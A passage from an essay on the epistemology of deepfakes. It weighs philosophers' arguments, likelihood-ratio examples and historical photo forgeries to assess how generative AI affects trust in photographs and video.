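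Rini can accept this, because she grants that still photographs may already have lost their special status. She answers that video has since taken over as the check on photographs. The decades after Photoshop would then be a poor guide to the present, because people could still turn to video when they doubted a picture. Habgood-Coote doubts that testimony ever needed one independent foundation, since people can also check different witnesses and publications against one another. Historians work this way, but it takes time and works only if the sources are independent.

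### Fallis on how much evidence fakes destroy

The philosopher Don Fallis takes a position between these two. In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), he argues that fakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, also uses snakes to explain this. Some harmless snakes have nearly the same stripes as coral snakes. The more of these harmless snakes there are, the less a predator can learn from the stripes, even though the coral snakes haven't changed.

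The measure is how likely the picture is to appear if the event happened, divided by how likely it is to appear if the event didn't. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a politician took a bribe, and then a picture appears of the politician taking the money. If the chance of such a picture was 50% with a bribe and 0.5% without one, the ratio is 100. Multiplying the odds by 100 gives 100 to 4, so the viewer should now be 96% confident that the politician took a bribe.

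If easy fakes raise the second chance from 0.5% to 10%, the ratio falls to 5, the odds become 5 to 4, and the same picture justifies only 56% confidence. But if a newspaper checks its pictures well enough to keep the ratio at 100, its readers can still be 96% confident. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why trust based on a picture's source becomes more valuable as fakes get easier to make.

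The loss also depends on how believable the event was to begin with.

| Confidence before seeing the picture | Confidence after, at a ratio of 100 | Confidence after, at a ratio of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.8% | 95% |
| 20% | 96% | 56% |
| 1% | 50% | 5% |

A picture of something likely, such as a rush-hour traffic jam, loses almost nothing that matters, but a picture of something surprising loses nearly all its value as evidence. People could therefore still correctly believe most of the photographs they see, even if photographs became nearly useless for changing anyone's mind. A survey that measured only general trust in photographs would not detect this.

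Fallis, like Habgood-Coote, sees the change as one of degree, but he thinks it could be extreme. He told Axios (*Philosophers tackle deepfakes*, 2019) that if fakes became cheap and easy, photographs and videos would be "no more probative, than a drawing". Atencia-Linares and Artiga accept that fakes reduce the ratio but say Fallis hasn't shown that it will fall far enough to be a serious threat. How far it falls depends on how well the safeguards on photography hold up against generative AI.

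The ratio can also fall before many fakes exist. Harris argues that fakes threaten knowledge as soon as they are likely enough in a given setting, whether or not anyone has made one. If anybody could produce the bribery picture in a minute and several people had a motive, a careful viewer should already allow for the possibility that it is fake.

### Cost and skill

In *What the Photoshop Panic Should Have Taught Us About AI*, Barrie (2025), who teaches photography, offers a possible explanation for why alarm over digital photographs faded in the 2000s. As more people tried Photoshop, they found that convincing fakes were still hard to make and concluded that fakes wouldn't become widespread. If this is right, the alarm faded because people had judged the risk correctly, and we can infer little from it about AI-generated images, which take no skill to make.

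PetaPixel's *AI Empowers Fake Photos and Disinformation in Ways Photoshop Never Could* makes a similar argument. A good Photoshop composite requires suitable source photographs, careful cutting and an understanding of light, while a generator needs only a typed sentence and a few seconds. The article describes fake photographs as an "aberration" for most of Photoshop's history but gives no count of them.

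Whether fake photographs were rare depends on what counts as a fake. World Press Photo checked the files of top photojournalists and found that small alterations were fairly common, and Allan Detrich submitted nearly 80 altered pictures in 14 weeks. Wholly invented scenes that fooled large numbers of people seem to have been much rarer, though any that were never detected would be missing from the record. Barrie's explanation is therefore plausible for invented scenes but not for retouching in general.

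One reply is that misleading people with a photograph has always been easy, because a false caption is enough. In 1913 the New York American used one to present children playing in the sea as victims of a massacre. People kept trusting photographs for a century despite such captions, so the ease of deception alone doesn't destroy trust. But whoever writes a false caption must first find a suitable photograph, and investigators can find it too. In 1991 officials exposed a supposed picture of missing American airmen by tracing it to a photograph of Soviet farmers. Investigators can't do this with an image generated from scratch, because it has no original.

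The argument that easier fakery threatens trust in photographs has become much stronger since 2022. Atencia-Linares and Artiga wrote that a convincing deepfake required a graphics processor, editing skill, a lot of good footage and considerable time. They also conceded that photographs could lose their value as signals if technology made fakes as easy to produce as honest pictures. For still images this has largely happened. The extra effort and expense of lying, one of their four safeguards, has nearly gone, and the automatic workings of a camera offer no protection against images made without one.

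### Speed and volume

A forger with an AI generator can also respond to a challenge by making more fakes. In 2016 a reporter said that Corey Lewandowski, Donald Trump's campaign manager, had grabbed her arm. The campaign replied that none of the cameras present had captured it, but journalists then found two videos, from different angles, that showed it. Rini argues that these were convincing because nobody thought anyone could fake two matching videos overnight. Once people think someone could, a second recording no longer settles the matter.

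Under Fallis's ratio, the combined weight of several recordings depends heavily on whether they are independent. Three pictures with a ratio of 5 each have a combined ratio of 125 if they come from unconnected witnesses, which is enough to raise 20% confidence to 97%. If one person generated all three, they may together be worth little more than one. *Can You Believe a Photograph?* (JimK, 2004), a photographer's blog post about the Abu Ghraib pictures, credits their power partly to the large number of cameras and the speed with which the images spread. JimK thought these made large-scale manipulation almost impossible. Real cameras are even more common now, so genuine events should still produce many independent pictures, but it is hard to tell these from a set that one forger made to agree.

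Generators also make it possible to flood people with fakes. Atencia-Linares and Artiga have two replies to worries about volume. One is that believing pictures can be worthwhile even when most are fake, if the fakes are harmless. Suppose 60 of 100 pictures are fake, and wrongly rejecting a real one does ten times as much harm as believing a fake. Believing everything then does 60 units of harm, and rejecting everything does 400. The argument works for funny pictures of cats, which is their example, and perhaps for reports of broken bridges, but it fails for pictures used to claim refunds, where each fake costs the shop money.

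The other reply is that fakes depend on people trusting real photographs, just as a harmless snake's stripes protect it only while predators fear coral snakes. If imitators become too common, the imitation stops working. This limits forgers who want to be believed, but a balance between real photographs and fakes could still leave viewers with little reason to trust either. Other forgers benefit when people stop trusting photographs. Rini describes authoritarian governments that spread conflicting stories so that people give up on finding out what happened.

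A reliable count of the AI-generated images people see would help, but it would have to separate them by subject, because a few hundred generated images of air strikes weaken trust in news photographs more than a million generated images of kitchens.

### Realism

Early in 2023, Habgood-Coote could fairly say that deepfakes were less convincing than the alarm implied. The best-known political examples, of Presidents Zelensky and Putin, were crude. In the Zelensky video, the head sat off-centre on the neck and the skin was a different colour. His point about their quality is now out of date, but his argument about norms doesn't depend on it, because photographers could already make convincing fakes in the periods he describes.

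Realistic fake still pictures existed before AI generators. Viewers in the 2017 tests were only moderately good at telling retouched photographs from originals, with a d' between 0.56 and 0.80. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, d' was about 0.3 for images from Google's generator. The comparison is rough because the pictures and people differed, but it suggests that viewers' already limited ability to spot fakes has declined slightly. An unskilled person can now also produce a realistic fake of any scene.

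People can also start to doubt videos before fakes become realistic. Late in 2018 Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, appeared in a video after months out of public view following a stroke. Some opponents claimed it was computer-generated, and Rini reports that the accusation contributed to a failed coup. Bongo later reappeared, and the video now seems unlikely to have been a deepfake. His long absence had already made people suspicious, so we can't tell from this case what effect the technology alone would have had. But it suggests that knowing about a technique can matter politically before the technique works well.

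### Publication outside newsrooms

Lopes's explanation applies only when someone can be punished. A person posting anonymously doesn't risk losing a job, as PetaPixel points out, and a platform that bans their account can't easily stop them from opening another. Newsroom rules may continue to protect newspaper readers but do almost nothing for people who see pictures elsewhere.

This problem is older than generative AI. In 2004 a composite seemed to show John Kerry, then running for president, sharing a stage with the actress Jane Fonda, who had campaigned against the Vietnam War. Barrie describes how it spread online, in newspapers and on cable television with a false Associated Press credit. It was exposed about a week after The New York Times wrote about it. The forger evidently thought the agency's name would make the picture more believable, which supports the idea that people trust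 sources, but the name was as easy to fake as the photograph.

Habgood-Coote thinks that communities outside journalism can also enforce norms. In 2014 Shafiqah Hudson and I'Nasah Crockett started the hashtag #YourSlipIsShowing to expose Twitter accounts whose owners were pretending to be Black. He also suggests making "deepfake" a term of abuse, as reporters did with "fake" in the 1890s, and closing the forums where people share tools. These ideas are reasonable, but exposing an account with a hashtag doesn't necessarily punish its owner. The platforms' record is discouraging, since the audit that LeeYouk summarises found labels on only a third of the high-risk deepfakes it checked.

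Judging pictures by their source also requires sources that people trust. PetaPixel cites Gallup figures showing that 72% of Americans trusted the mass media in 1976 and 32% in 2023. Gallup's question wasn't about photographs, and someone who dislikes a newspaper's politics may still believe its pictures. But readers who wrongly think a careful newspaper is no more reliable than a stranger gain nothing from its care. In the bribery example, they would be 56% confident when they should be 96% confident.

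Moving trust from pictures to publishers also disadvantages people without a publisher. Rini notes that smartphone videos of police brutality have let Black Americans confront a public that didn't believe them. If an unknown witness's video has a ratio of 5 while a large newspaper's has 100, the witness needs the newspaper to vouch for it. The timeline for newsroom rules doesn't show how long such witnesses would take to regain the power to convince the public with a phone video.

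### Video as a check on photographs

Rini lists several reasons faked video might do more damage than Photoshop did, including that video feels more like reality. The most important for photographs is that people have used video to check them. In 2019 a picture seemed to show Joe Biden sucking his wife's finger at a campaign rally. A journalist who suspected it was doctored looked for a video, which showed something only slightly less strange. "We're falling down one ledge at a time," she told Axios, adding that she couldn't see another ledge below video. The article suggests 3D video as a possible replacement because it was still expensive to fake, but that would help only while it stayed expensive.

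The experiments on the liar's dividend support part of her account, since politicians' false denials worked better against written reports than against video. But the experiments took place before convincing AI-generated video was widely available. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* cites research by Köbis and colleagues in which people did no better than chance at telling deepfakes from real videos and overestimated their ability to do so. The dismissal of the Alex Pretti video in 2026 is the kind of event she predicted, but it doesn't show that video has lost its general authority. Repeating the liar's dividend experiments now would be a good test, and her case would be much stronger if denials worked as well against video as against text.

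She expected serious effects within perhaps five or ten years of 2020, and that period hasn't ended. She also warns that people can't return to the habits of the early nineteenth century, before recordings existed, because nobody alive has practised them and news now travels instantly. This is a reason to expect a slower adjustment than the dates of newsroom rules suggest, though she doesn't estimate how much slower.

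Her argument doesn't explain why people believed photographs around 1900, when hardly any event had been filmed and video therefore couldn't have kept photographs credible. The difficulty of faking a news photograph may have helped, although two girls fooled Arthur Conan Doyle with photographs of cardboard fairies. Video was still hard to fake after Photoshop made retouching easier. Generative AI has made both photographs and video easy to fake within a few years, and the intervals for the earlier techniques all come from before this happened.
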